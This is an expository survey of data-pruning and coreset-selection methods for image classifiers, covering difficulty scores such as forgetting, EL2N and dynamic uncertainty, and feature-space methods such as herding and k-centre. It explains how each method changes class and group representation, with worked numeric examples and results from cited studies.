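# How data pruning chooses which training examples to drop, and how it changes the representation of classes and groups

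## What data pruning does and how to measure under-representation

Data pruning removes part of a training set before a machine-learning model trains on it. The aim is to use less computation and still get a model about as accurate as one trained on the full set. Many researchers also call this coreset selection. They choose a subset once, in advance, and train the final model only on that subset. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories, or classes.

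Researchers prune data because accuracy improves slowly as the training set grows. Test error tends to fall as a power law in the size of the training set, and Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, note that going from 3% error to 2% might take ten times as much data, compute or energy. This suggests that many examples are largely redundant. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, they used their own score to choose 20% of the images to drop and reached 90.5% top-5 accuracy (the right class was among the model's five best guesses), against 90.8% with all the data. Dropping 20% at random gave 89.9%, so careful selection improved accuracy by about half a point, hardly more than the variation they saw between repeated runs. Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025), in *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*,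 also cite memory, storage and carbon emissions as reasons to prune, and mention settings such as autonomous driving where storage is limited.

Moser and colleagues also define the problem formally as finding, for a given budget, the subset S of the training set such that a model trained on S has the lowest expected loss on new examples from the same source. This expected loss is an average over all the data, with no term for individual classes. If a class makes up 1% of the data, a drop to zero accuracy on that class lowers average accuracy by at most one percentage point.

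### The usual procedure

Most methods first train a query model, a preliminary model used only to score the examples. Each score usually measures how hard the example is. A keep rule then selects a subset of the examples based on their scores, and a new model is trained on that subset.

Sorscher and colleagues analysed this procedure for a perceptron, a very simple model that separates two classes with a flat boundary. They assumed a query perceptron trained for only a few passes over the data. They scored each example by its margin, which is how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary, so harder examples have smaller margins. They then kept the fraction of examples with the smallest margins and trained a new perceptron on them to completion. Pruning for deep networks follows the same steps but uses different scores.

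*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) expresses the common keep rule as a quantile. To prune a fraction s of the data, the rule keeps every example whose score is at or above the s-quantile of all scores. Pruning changes class shares because the same threshold applies to every class, so the number of examples kept from each class depends only on where that class's scores lie relative to the threshold.

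How to score examples and how to decide which to keep based on those scores are separate choices. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined each of five scores with several rules: keep the hardest examples, keep the easiest, keep those nearest the median, or sort the scores into 50 bins and draw from each. Some other methods choose examples by their embeddings (the feature vectors a model uses to represent them) or by their effect on validation performance, rather than ranking them by difficulty.

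Choosing which examples to keep also takes time. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, timed the whole pipeline and found that nearly all the selection time goes into training the query model and scanning the full dataset, neither of which gets faster when the target subset is smaller. On ImageNet, choosing a 5% subset took 62 to 77% of the total time for the non-trivial methods they timed. They then compared strategies at eight time budgets on each of two smaller image datasets. One of three simple strategies won each of the sixteen comparisons: training on a class-balanced random subset, drawing fresh random subsets during training, or training on the full data for fewer passes. Reusing one subset for many training runs spreads the selection time across them, but a random subset takes almost no time to select.

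Data pruning differs from three techniques with similar names or aims. Dataset distillation builds a small synthetic training set, whereas data pruning keeps real examples. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (2026) sets out this contrast formally. Active learning starts from unlabelled data and chooses which examples to have labelled. Network pruning removes weights from the model and doesn't change the data, although *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that in medical imaging it also generally hurts the rare classes first.

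### Rare and hard, class and group

In long-tailed data, where a few classes have many examples and many classes have few, the classes with few examples are often the ones a model finds hard. But some classes can be harder than others even when all have the same number of examples. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, trained five networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard sets of small images in 10 and 100 classes of equal size. On CIFAR-10 the networks recognised 89% of cats, against an average of 95% over all classes. On CIFAR-100 they recognised 95% of motorcycles and 51% of boys.

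According to *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025), earlier studies of long-tailed data found that models classify some small classes more accurately than large ones. In *Beyond Static Costs*, Shinde, Shrey and colleagues (2026) offer a plausible reason: most airplanes share one shape, so a network can learn them from few pictures, while dogs vary so much in breed and body shape that even a large class may stay hard to learn.

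The difficulty scores used in pruning measure how hard an example is, but don't directly measure how rare it is. Although people use them to score single examples, they also sort classes by difficulty. *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance* (2024) reports that, across 100 networks and three simple image datasets, the number of hard examples in a class tracked that class's error rate very closely. Pruning a balanced dataset by difficulty usually leaves it unbalanced.

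A class is a label the model must predict. A group is a part of the data defined at least partly by an attribute other than the label, such as skin tone. The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a model can do well by looking only at the background. The two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. A waterbird on land is a bias-conflicting example, meaning one that breaks the misleading pattern. Pruning could keep half of each class and still remove every waterbird on land, and you couldn't detect the loss by counting the examples in each class.

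### Measures of representation

Take a dataset with 900 examples of class A and 100 of class B. Pruning leaves 480 of A and 20 of B.

| | Before | After | Retention rate | Share before | Share after | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 480 | 53% | 90% | 96% | 1.07 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 20% | 10% | 4% | 0.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Density is the fraction of the whole dataset that remains after pruning, here 0.5. Some papers instead report the pruning ratio, which is one minus the density. The retention rate is the fraction of a single class or group that remains. The ratio of shares is a group's share of the dataset after pruning divided by its share before. Pruning under-represents the group relative to the original data if this ratio is below 1, and over-represents it if the ratio is above 1. The ratio also equals the group's retention rate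 divided by the density, which for B is 0.20 / 0.5 = 0.4, so it is easy to calculate from published figures.

Total variation distance condenses the change over all classes into one number. If p is a class's share before pruning and q its share after, the distance is half the sum of |q − p| over the classes:

½ (|0.96 − 0.90| + |0.04 − 0.10|) = 0.06

The distance is the fraction of surviving examples that someone would have to swap to restore the original proportions, in this case 6%, or 30 out of 500. Small classes barely affect it. Even if pruning had removed B entirely, the distance would have been only 0.10. It also doesn't show which class lost share, so it needs to be reported with the individual ratios.

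Ratios are also incomplete because they don't show how many examples are left. A class can keep its exact share and still have too few examples to learn from. Vysogorets and colleagues therefore report the minimum number of samples per class, which is 20 in the example.

All of these measures describe the subset. For the model trained on it, worst-class accuracy is its accuracy on the class where it does worst, and worst-group accuracy is the same measure for groups. Average accuracy is a poor substitute because a model that labels everything A scores 90% on test data with the original mix, even though its worst-class accuracy is zero. The sensible comparison is with a model trained on the full data, since that model may already do badly on some classes or groups. For example, Vysogorets and colleagues measured a worst-class accuracy of only 35.8% for VGG-19, a common image network, trained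 on all of CIFAR-100.

### Random pruning as the baseline

Uniform random pruning gives every example the same chance of staying and needs no query model. *Dataset Pruning from First Principles* (Schuller and Ganacim, 2026) explains that it is also unbiased, meaning that averages over the subset equal averages over the full data in expectation. These averages include the loss and its gradient for a model with fixed parameters. A class's share is also an average, counting 1 for each member and 0 for every other example, so random pruning preserves the share of every class and group on average, including unlabeled groups.

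Random pruning preserves class proportions only on average. In the 900/100 example, a random half contains 50 examples of B in expectation, with a standard deviation of a little under 5, so most draws contain between 41 and 59. A draw with 20 would be extremely unlikely, so a result like the one in the table points to the selection method rather than chance. At a density of 0.05, the expected number is 5 and the standard deviation about 2, so B's share could easily be 6% or 14%. Class-balanced random pruning removes this variation by fixing the number drawn from each class. Liu and Han treat it as a separate baseline called "Uniform", which is easy to confuse with unbalanced random pruning.

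Preserving each group's share of the data does not guarantee that the trained model will treat the groups equally. When Dharmasiri and colleagues trained classifiers on smaller and smaller random subsets of Waterbirds, average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. The small groups kept roughly their share of the data, but the smallest subsets contained very few pictures of them.

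Whether random pruning does better or worse than a selection method depends on the method. Moser and colleagues say random pruning tends to become suboptimal when more than 90% of the data is removed. In *Data Pruning* (2026), however, random subsets beat both of the scoring methods tested at the most extreme cuts. Liu and Han found examples of both outcomes. With 10% of Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) kept, the best selection method beat random pruning by 3.9 percentage points. With 5% of CIFAR-10 kept, choosing the hardest examples by an early-training error score gave 15.0% accuracy, while the worst of 30 random subsets gave 55.5%.

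### One score, two opposite skews

The same score skews the data in opposite directions depending on whether the keep rule retains the low-scoring or high-scoring examples. Suppose the survivors in the example, 480 of A and 20 of B, were the easiest half of the data. Keeping the hardest half instead would retain the other 420 of A and 80 of B. B's share would then be 16% instead of 4%, and its ratio 1.6 instead of 0.4. The total variation distance is 0.06 in both cases.

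When pruning keeps less than half the data, some examples in the middle of the score range are dropped whether the rule keeps the hardest or the easiest, so a class with middling scores can shrink under either rule. Sorscher and colleagues found that on ImageNet, pruning from either end made class sizes more unequal, because in many classes nearly all the images had low scores and in others nearly all had high ones. The rule affects which classes shrink most. Keeping the hardest examples puts easy classes at risk, and *RCAP* (2026) warns that at high pruning rates it can discard classes whose examples all have low error.

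Pruning can also raise or lower a group's share of the data, depending on whether it keeps hard or easy examples. Dharmasiri and colleagues used EL2N, a score based on the size of the query model's error, to keep 10% of a set of car photographs in which a second object usually accompanies one type of car. They measured the strength of this misleading pattern by its bias level, the largest ratio of an object's frequency within one class to its frequency in the data overall. The bias level was 1.54 when they kept the hardest examples, 1.92 for a random subset, and 2.0 when they kept the easiest. If the two classes are equal in size and the pattern is equally strong in both, bias-conflicting pictures, the minority group, made up about 23%, 4% and 0% of these subsets, compared with 5% of the original data.

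Some pruning methods in use keep the hardest examples, and others keep the easiest. Sorscher and colleagues showed in theory, and then on CIFAR-10, that keeping the hardest works best when data is abundant and keeping the easiest works best when it is scarce. A model learns the rough outline of the task from easy examples. Hard examples refine that outline, which helps only if the model has already learned it. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves a similar result for rules that either keep or drop each example. A slightly modified keep-hardest rule is optimal when examples are plentiful relative to the number of input features, and keep-easiest is optimal when they are few. Someone who switches rules only to improve average accuracy will also reverse, perhaps without noticing, which classes and groups the pruned data favours.

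## Scores taken from training: forgetting, GraNd, EL2N and dynamic uncertainty

Forgetting, GraNd, EL2N and dynamic uncertainty are all computed from the query model's training run. Forgetting and dynamic uncertainty track each example through the whole run, while GraNd and EL2N can be computed near its start. The papers that introduced these scores all recommend keeping the highest-scoring examples. For forgetting, GraNd and EL2N, these are the hardest examples, but dynamic uncertainty scores highest the examples on which the model keeps changing its prediction, so it can drop very hard examples as well as easy ones.

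### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose an earlier task while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, looked for the same effect among single examples within one task. For each example they recorded whether the network classified it correctly (acc = 1) or not (acc = 0), and counted how often this value fell:

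forgetting score = number of times acc goes from 1 to 0 between one check and the next

Checking every example after every update would take too much computation, so the forgetting study checked an example only when it came up in a minibatch, the small batch of examples used for one update. This gives about one check per epoch (a full pass over the training data). An example with the record wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right scores 2 because it goes from right to wrong twice. The true number may be higher, because the network can forget and relearn an example between checks.

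Many examples stay correctly classified once the network has learned them. Across five training runs, these "unforgettable" examples made up 91.7% of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 31.3% of CIFAR-10. They tend to be obvious pictures, such as a plane in a clear sky. The pictures forgotten most often have unusual features, such as a truck against a brown background.

The pruning rule sorts examples by forgetting count and drops those with the lowest counts first, breaking ties at random. Toneva and colleagues used it to drop 30% of CIFAR-10 and 80% of MNIST while keeping accuracy about the same. The ranking contributed less to the MNIST result than it seems to, because more than 90% of the digits tie at zero and the 80% dropped was in effect a random sample of the digits that the network never forgot.

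Examples that the network never learns need special treatment. The paper's pseudocode starts every count at zero and adds one only when a right answer turns wrong, so an example that the network always gets wrong ends with a count of zero, the same as the easiest examples. The paper's text treats such examples as forgotten infinitely often when sorting, but a programmer who copies only the pseudocode will miss this correction. InterpretDL, a code library for interpreting models, records them under a count of −1. That separates them from the easy examples, but anyone who sorts by count and drops the lowest counts first will remove them before everything else.

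The choice can decide whether a rare class survives. Take the earlier dataset with 900 examples of class A and 100 of class B, and suppose that the query model labels everything A throughout its training. It never forgets an A and never learns a B. Now prune to a density of 0.5:

| Count for never-learned examples | A kept | B kept | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| 0 | about 450 | about 50 | about 10% |
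| −1 | 500 | 0 | 0% |

With a count of zero every example ties, and the rule turns into random pruning.

The problem mostly disappears in long runs on small, balanced datasets because, as the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) notes, networks usually end up classifying every training example correctly. It matters more when the query model trains briefly. Liu and Han, for example, trained theirs on ImageNet for ten epochs. Ten checks can record at most five forgetting events, and ten epochs give the model little time to learn the hardest photographs even once.

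Forgetting scores are fairly stable from run to run. Toneva and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.89 between the counts from two runs, and 0.98 between totals over two sets of five runs. But the scores take a long time to settle. On CIFAR-10, the ranking became very stable only after about 75 of 200 epochs, although 25 gave a reasonable approximation.

### GraNd and EL2N

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, wanted a score that they could compute within the first few epochs. They began with a single training update. In an update, each example moves the network's weights in proportion to its gradient g, the vector of slopes of its loss with respect to the weights. Suppose that one example is missing from the batch. The weights then move slightly differently, and this changes how fast the loss falls on every other example. Paul and colleagues showed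 that the change is at most c‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the missing example's gradient and c doesn't depend on which example is missing. So an example with a short gradient can't have much effect on what the network learns about the others at that step. The GraNd score (for "gradient normed") is the expected length of the gradient at time t:

GraNd = E ‖g‖

The expectation is taken over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. Paul and colleagues estimated it by averaging over ten separately trained networks, and found this averaging essential.

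GraNd gives only an upper bound on how much an example matters. Large gradients from different examples can cancel out, so an example with a high score may still matter little.

EL2N (for "error L2-norm") is a cheaper approximation. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient of an example is a sum over classes:

g = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ψₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest, and ψₖ is the gradient of the network's raw output for class k. If the vectors ψₖ are roughly perpendicular to one another, and about equally long across classes and examples, then the length of g is proportional to the length of the error vector p − y. This leaves a score that needs only the network's predictions:

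EL2N = E ‖p − y‖

In an example with three classes where the first is the correct label, a network that predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has an error of (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05), whose length is √(0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.12. If it predicts (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the error is (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1) and the length is √(0.64 + 0.49 + 0.01) = 1.07. The maximum is √2, or about 1.41, when the network is certain of one wrong class. A prediction of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) gives the true class the same 0.2 but scores 0.98, because the score is lower when the remaining probability is spread over several wrong classes than when most of it is on one.

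To prune with EL2N, Paul and colleagues trained ten networks for 10 or 20 epochs, computed the error length for every training example in each network, and averaged the results across networks. They then dropped the lowest-scoring examples and trained a new network from scratch on the rest. They could remove half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, and a quarter of CIFAR-100 while losing at most about one percentage point. The lowest-scoring examples were simple, typical views of their class, while the highest-scoring ones were blurry or had odd angles and unexpected backgrounds.

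The first published version of *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* also reported that GraNd works on an untrained network. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, could not reproduce this and traced the result to a bug in a software library. Paul and colleagues have since corrected the paper, and now report that GraNd scores from untrained networks don't perform well. This makes sense, because random weights contain no information about the labels, so an image's expected score is the same whatever its label. Older papers and code may still rely on the mistaken result.

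### Dynamic uncertainty

He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty*, objected that large errors can come from hard examples or from wrong labels, and that error alone can't tell the two apart. They measured how much the prediction for an example varies instead. After each epoch they record p, the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. They take the standard deviation of p over a window of J successive epochs, starting at epoch k:

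Uₖ = √[ Σⱼ (pₖ₊ⱼ − p̄ₖ)² / (J − 1) ]

where p̄ₖ is the mean of p in the window. They then slide the window through the whole training run and average all the values of Uₖ. Their windows covered 10 epochs. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) describes the score in words as an average variance, but gives the same formula, with the square root.

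Examples that the network always gets right and examples that it always gets wrong both have low scores. A window of four epochs is enough to show this:

| Example | Labelled-class probability over four epochs | Uₖ |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.95, 0.97, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.013 |
| Always wrong | 0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.013 |
| Changing | 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.29 |

The sliding window also lowers the score of an example that the network learns once and then remembers, because a high score requires p to keep changing during training. If p jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 halfway through 300 epochs and stays there, the standard deviation over the whole run is 0.4, which is very high. But only 9 of the 290 windows contain the jump, so the dynamic uncertainty is about 0.01.

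He and colleagues tested the method by pruning ImageNet and training a Swin Transformer, an image network, on the remaining images. The same model trained on the full dataset reached 79.58% accuracy.

| Density | Random | Forgetting | EL2N | Dynamic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 77.82% | 78.70% | 78.51% | 79.54% |
| 0.70 | 77.18% | 78.27% | 78.15% | 79.14% |
| 0.60 | 75.93% | 77.55% | 75.87% | 78.49% |
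| 0.50 | 74.54% | 74.32% | 71.10% | 77.64% |

They also plotted which quarter of the data each method removed. EL2N removed only easy examples. Forgetting removed more easy examples and fewer hard ones than dynamic uncertainty. Dynamic uncertainty removed a large part of the easy examples and many of the hard ones whose probability stayed low throughout training.

If the query model gives every member of a hard or rare class a low probability throughout training, dynamic uncertainty treats them like label errors and drops them early. EL2N would rank the same examples highest and keep them all. He and colleagues' method has no class balancing to prevent this loss, which could occur even with a gain in overall accuracy on ImageNet.

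### Rare, atypical and mislabelled examples

Forgetting, GraNd and EL2N tend to give high scores to at least three kinds of example: rare, atypical and mislabelled. Rare examples resemble few others, so most updates don't help the network classify them. Atypical examples belong to a common class but lack its usual features, like a car photographed from a strange angle. Mislabelled examples have the features of one class and the label of another, so training on correctly labelled pictures of the first class increases the error on them. The error on all three kinds stays high for longer. If the network does fit such an example, later updates can easily undo it, which adds to the forgetting count.

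EL2N can give a useful picture and a mislabelled one the same score. Suppose that, on the Waterbirds dataset, the query model relies on the background and gives a genuine waterbird on land a probability of 0.1 for "waterbird" and 0.9 for "landbird". It gives the same probabilities to a landbird on land that somebody has mislabelled as a waterbird. Both error vectors are (−0.9, 0.9), so both pictures have an EL2N score of 1.27. The genuine waterbird, a bias-conflicting example, is one of the most useful pictures in the dataset, while the mislabelled landbird is harmful. EL2N can't separate them because it uses only the prediction and the label, which are the same for both pictures.

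Experiments with deliberately wrong labels confirm that mislabelled examples get high scores. Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random. None of the relabelled pictures was unforgettable, and the most forgotten pictures were relabelled ones. Paul and colleagues found that corrupting a picture's label also tends to raise its EL2N score.

Keeping the hardest examples retains all three kinds and concentrates the label errors. Suppose 500 of 50,000 examples have wrong labels, and all 500 are among the hardest 5%. They make up 1% of the full data, 10% of the subset at a density of 0.1, and 20% at a density of 0.05. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites this rising share as one reason why hardest-first selection loses accuracy. Keeping the easiest examples gives cleaner labels but also removes rare and atypical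 examples, including every bias-conflicting picture that the query model finds hard.

Keeping the middle of the ranking is a compromise, and the best cutoff depends on how noisy the labels are and how much of the data is kept. Paul and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by EL2N and trained on a window containing 40% of the examples, which they moved from the easy end to the hard end. Accuracy rose until the window included the very hardest examples. The best window left out about the 500 hardest, or 1% of the data. When they randomised 10% of the labels, the best window left out more. With clean labels and half the data kept, leaving out the hardest examples no longer helped.

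They suggest choosing the window with a validation set, and they warn against dropping the hardest examples without checking against it. The warning draws on theoretical work by Vitaly Feldman, which found that memorising a training example can improve accuracy on new data when that example is the only representative of a small subpopulation. A validation set is only a partial safeguard. If the window is chosen for the best average accuracy, a subpopulation that makes up a tiny part of the validation set will barely influence the choice, and pruning may remove it unnoticed.

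EL2N also doesn't seem to single out these lone representatives. Paul and colleagues compared EL2N scores with memorisation values, which measure how much a network's success on an example depends on training on that example. They saw no correlation between the two across 1,015 CIFAR-100 images.

Dynamic uncertainty should remove many wrongly labelled examples, as long as the network never fits their labels. He and colleagues show some of the hard ImageNet photographs that the method dropped, including one of a cowboy boot labelled "buckle", in which the buckle fills only a small area. They also show hard photographs that it kept, including one of black swans swimming with white ones. These pictures are encouraging, but they are a handful chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how many correctly labelled rare examples the method also dropped.

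Training in two stages may better distinguish rare examples from mislabelled ones. *Memorization in deep learning* describes a measure of this kind, second-split forgetting time. Researchers train a network on one part of the data, continue training it on a held-out part, and record when it forgets each of the original examples. The network should forget mislabelled examples sooner, because the held-out part will usually contain many correctly labelled pictures that contradict a wrong label, but may contain nothing that contradicts the correct label of a rare example.

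### How far the scores agree

Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained a small image network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and compared a range of difficulty scores, including forgetting, GraNd and EL2N. Averaged over the runs, the scores ranked the examples similarly, with all rank correlations above 0.6. A single underlying factor, to which all the scores contributed about equally, accounted for about 85% of the variation. Kwok, Anand and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly measure one common notion of difficulty.

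Their comparison didn't include dynamic uncertainty, and there is good reason not to extend the conclusion to it. EL2N rises steadily as the probability of the true class falls, whereas dynamic uncertainty is low when that probability stays near 0 or near 1. Kwok and colleagues say it is unclear how measures based on variance over training relate to the factors they found.

The scores also vary from one training run to the next, especially for harder examples. When Kwok and colleagues averaged a score over five runs, and then over another five, a typical example moved up or down the ranking by 3 to 10% of the dataset. When they split the data at the median, 5 to 20% of the examples fell on different sides in the two averages. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.98 that Toneva and colleagues report for forgetting, because many examples have nearly equal scores, and small changes can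 move a lot of them across a threshold without altering the overall order much. Scores from one or a few runs are therefore weak evidence of whether pruning based on another run would remove a particular small group.

Two scores can correlate strongly over a whole dataset but choose small subsets of unequal quality. Liu and Han selected 10% of Tiny ImageNet with several methods and trained a larger network on each subset. The forgetting subset did 1.1 points better than a random one, and the EL2N subset did 19.1 points worse. Timing may explain some of this gap, since their EL2N scores came from the first epoch and their forgetting scores from 40 epochs.

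### Why keeping only the hardest fails in small subsets

Keeping the hardest examples works well when pruning removes a modest part of the data, but Paul and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply at extreme levels of pruning with both GraNd and EL2N. They suspected that the rule was excluding whole subpopulations, leaving a small number of very difficult examples with too little variety.

Zheng and colleagues tested this idea by measuring coverage. They represented each picture by its features in a network trained on all the data, and computed the average distance from a test picture to the nearest picture in the pruned training set. A shorter distance means better coverage. They also proved that if the loss changes only gradually from one point to another, and the model fits every kept example perfectly, its loss on the full training set can't exceed a limit that grows with the distance between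 the data and the kept examples.

Easy examples tend to lie in the dense parts of the feature space, where each one has many neighbours. One kept picture there covers many others, while a hard picture in a sparse region covers few. When pruning is light, plenty of easy examples remain. When it is heavy, a hardest-first rule can empty the dense regions completely, although most test pictures fall there. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues measured:

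| Density | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, forgetting | Distance, random | Distance, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 94.33% | 95.36% | 0.496 | 0.492 |
| 0.5 | 93.40% | 95.29% | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| 0.3 | 90.94% | 90.56% | 0.532 | 0.551 |
| 0.2 | 87.98% | 62.74% | 0.552 | 0.580 |
| 0.1 | 79.04% | 34.03% | 0.589 | 0.631 |

Coverage gets worse for forgetting at about the point where its accuracy falls behind, but this can't fully explain the lower accuracy. The forgetting subset at a density of 0.2 has slightly better coverage than the random subset at 0.1 (0.580 against 0.589) and twice as many examples, yet its accuracy is 16 points lower. The examples themselves must also be poor for training a network from scratch. Many are ambiguous, some have wrong labels, and there are few ordinary examples to outweigh them.

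Another of their experiments supports this. They put easy examples back by sampling across the whole range of forgetting scores. At a density of 0.1, this raised accuracy from 34.03% to 59.35%, still well below random pruning. To beat random pruning, they also had to discard the hardest examples.

The benchmark by Liu and Han shows that hardest-first selection can fail even when it doesn't remove entire classes. One of its CIFAR-10 subsets was perfectly balanced, because it applied EL2N separately within each of the ten classes and kept the 250 hardest pictures from each. That subset gave the 15.0% accuracy mentioned earlier, against 55.5% for the worst random subset.

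Liu and Han had computed the EL2N scores after one epoch, earlier than Paul and colleagues recommend, so they repeated the test with scores from epochs 10 and 20. They also reran the other selections, so the numbers for the first epoch differ slightly from those in the original test.

| Selection | Density 0.05 | Density 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| EL2N, epoch 1 | 14.12% | 28.80% |
| EL2N, epoch 10 | 25.07% | 38.23% |
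| EL2N, epoch 20 | 32.13% | 46.44% |
| Random | 61.96% | 72.76% |

Scoring at epoch 20 narrowed the gap to random pruning by about two-fifths at both densities. Scoring too early therefore made the original result worse, but even with the later scores, hardest-first selection was still 26 to 30 points below random pruning.

The failure occurs on retinal scans as well as on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Liu and Han tested EL2N on a four-class set of scans where a network trained on all the data is almost perfect. When they kept only 5% of the data, the subset chosen by EL2N gave 27.65% accuracy, while a random subset of the same size came within one percentage point of the accuracy from the full data.

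Liu and Han also measured how far each ImageNet photograph was from the centre of its class, using the feature space of a separate, pretrained network. A method that sampled each class evenly would take 20% of its examples from the farthest fifth. At a density of 0.05, EL2N took 48% of its examples from there.

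## Selection by position in feature space: herding, k-centre and contextual diversity

A difficulty score rates each example on its own, so a hardest-first rule can keep a hundred nearly identical photographs. Herding, k-centre and contextual diversity choose examples one at a time, and each choice depends on the ones before it.

Herding, k-centre and contextual diversity need a position for every example. Herding and k-centre normally use the example's embedding, taken from the query model's last layer before the output. Contextual diversity uses the model's predicted class probabilities. None of these positions requires a label, so the methods can run on the whole dataset at once, in which case the positions determine how many examples each class keeps. The methods can also run separately within each class, with a fixed number of examples per class, so that the positions determine only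 which examples represent the class.

### Herding

Herding tries to keep the average embedding of the subset close to the average embedding of the full data. Let μ be the full average and S the sum of the embeddings chosen so far. The T-th choice goes as follows:

1. Calculate Tμ − S. An example at exactly this position would make the subset's average equal μ.
2. Add the remaining example nearest to this position.
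3. Update S and repeat until the subset is full.

If the choices so far fall too much to one side of the average, the target moves to the other side. For instance, if the average is 5 and the first choice is at 6, the next target is 2 × 5 − 6 = 4.

Welling (2009), in *Herding Dynamical Weights to Learn*, designed the procedure for a different purpose: generating artificial examples that reproduce known averages, such as how often two companies default together. The procedure keeps one weight for each feature. At every step it produces the example with the largest weighted sum of features, then adds to each weight the target average minus the feature's value in that example. The weight of a feature that has appeared too rarely keeps growing until the procedure produces an example with that feature.

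Chen, Welling and Smola (2012), in *Super-Samples from Kernel Herding*, showed that this amounts to greedily moving the average towards its target if the weights start at the target averages and all feature vectors have the same length. They also used herding to pick a small subset from an existing sample of 100,000 points, which is much closer to data pruning. Pruning code usually applies this greedy rule directly, so it can choose different examples from Welling's original update when the embeddings differ in length.

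Chen and colleagues proved that the error in the average of T chosen examples falls in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for random sampling. Herding favours dense regions but moves away from examples it has already chosen, so it avoids the accidental clumps and gaps of a random draw. The proof allows herding to choose the same point repeatedly, but pruning does not, so the rate is only a rough guide for large subsets of a finite dataset. Chen and colleagues also suggested using herding to choose data for labelling, but few people have done so, according to *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024).

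A matching average doesn't guarantee a matching distribution. Two clusters at −1 and 1 have the same average as one cluster at 0. Chen and colleagues address this with a kernel, a similarity function that in effect replaces each embedding with a much longer list of features. With some kernels, including the Gaussian, the whole distribution of the chosen points approaches the original. The herding code most common in pruning research uses plain distances between embeddings, so it matches only the average.

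### K-centre

K-centre tries to leave no example far from the subset. For a subset of size k, it minimises the covering radius δ:

δ = maxᵢ minⱼ distance(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where i runs over the whole dataset and j over the chosen examples. The inner minimum finds the nearest chosen neighbour of each example, and the outer maximum picks out the example that has the worst one. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast way to find the best subset in every case. The usual approach is greedy:

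1. Start with one example.
2. For every other example, record the distance to its nearest chosen neighbour.
3. Add the example for which this distance is largest.
4. Update the distances and repeat until the subset is full.

The resulting radius is never more than twice the smallest possible one. DeepCore, a widely used code library (Guo, Zhao and Bai, 2022), starts selection from a random example, while Liu and Han start from the one nearest the centre of the class.

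Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed this method for choosing which images to label. They justified it with a bound on the difference between the average loss on the full data and the average loss on the subset. With probability at least 1 − γ,

difference ≤ δ(λₗ + λₚLC) + √(L² ln(1/γ) / 2n)

Here λₗ and λₚ limit how quickly the loss and the true class probabilities can change with position, L is the largest possible loss, C is the number of classes, and n is the size of the full dataset. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the subset, so an extra example lowers it only by reducing δ.

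Like the bound by Zheng and colleagues, this one assumes that the model fits every chosen example perfectly. The analysis of neural networks also covers a loss based on the distance between probability vectors, not the cross-entropy loss that Sener and Savarese used in their experiments. The constants can be very large for a deep network. The result is better read as a reason to care about coverage than as a useful estimate of a model's error.

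Zheng and colleagues measured coverage by the average distance to the nearest kept example, whereas k-centre uses the maximum. A single isolated example can therefore determine δ, and the greedy algorithm will always select it next, whether it shows a rare bird or is a corrupted file. Sener and Savarese describe a variant that may leave a set number of outliers uncovered. This limits the damage from bad data, but it could also discard a small, isolated group.

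### A hundred points on a line

Suppose 100 examples have embeddings that are single numbers, with 97 common examples at 0 and 3 rare ones at 10. The average embedding is then 0.3.

Herding begins with a common point, because 0 is closer than 10 to the average. After T − 1 common points, it has to choose between another common point, which leaves the subset's average at 0, and a rare one, which moves the average to 10/T. It prefers the rare point only when 10/T is closer than 0 to 0.3:

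10/T − 0.3 < 0.3, so T > 16.7

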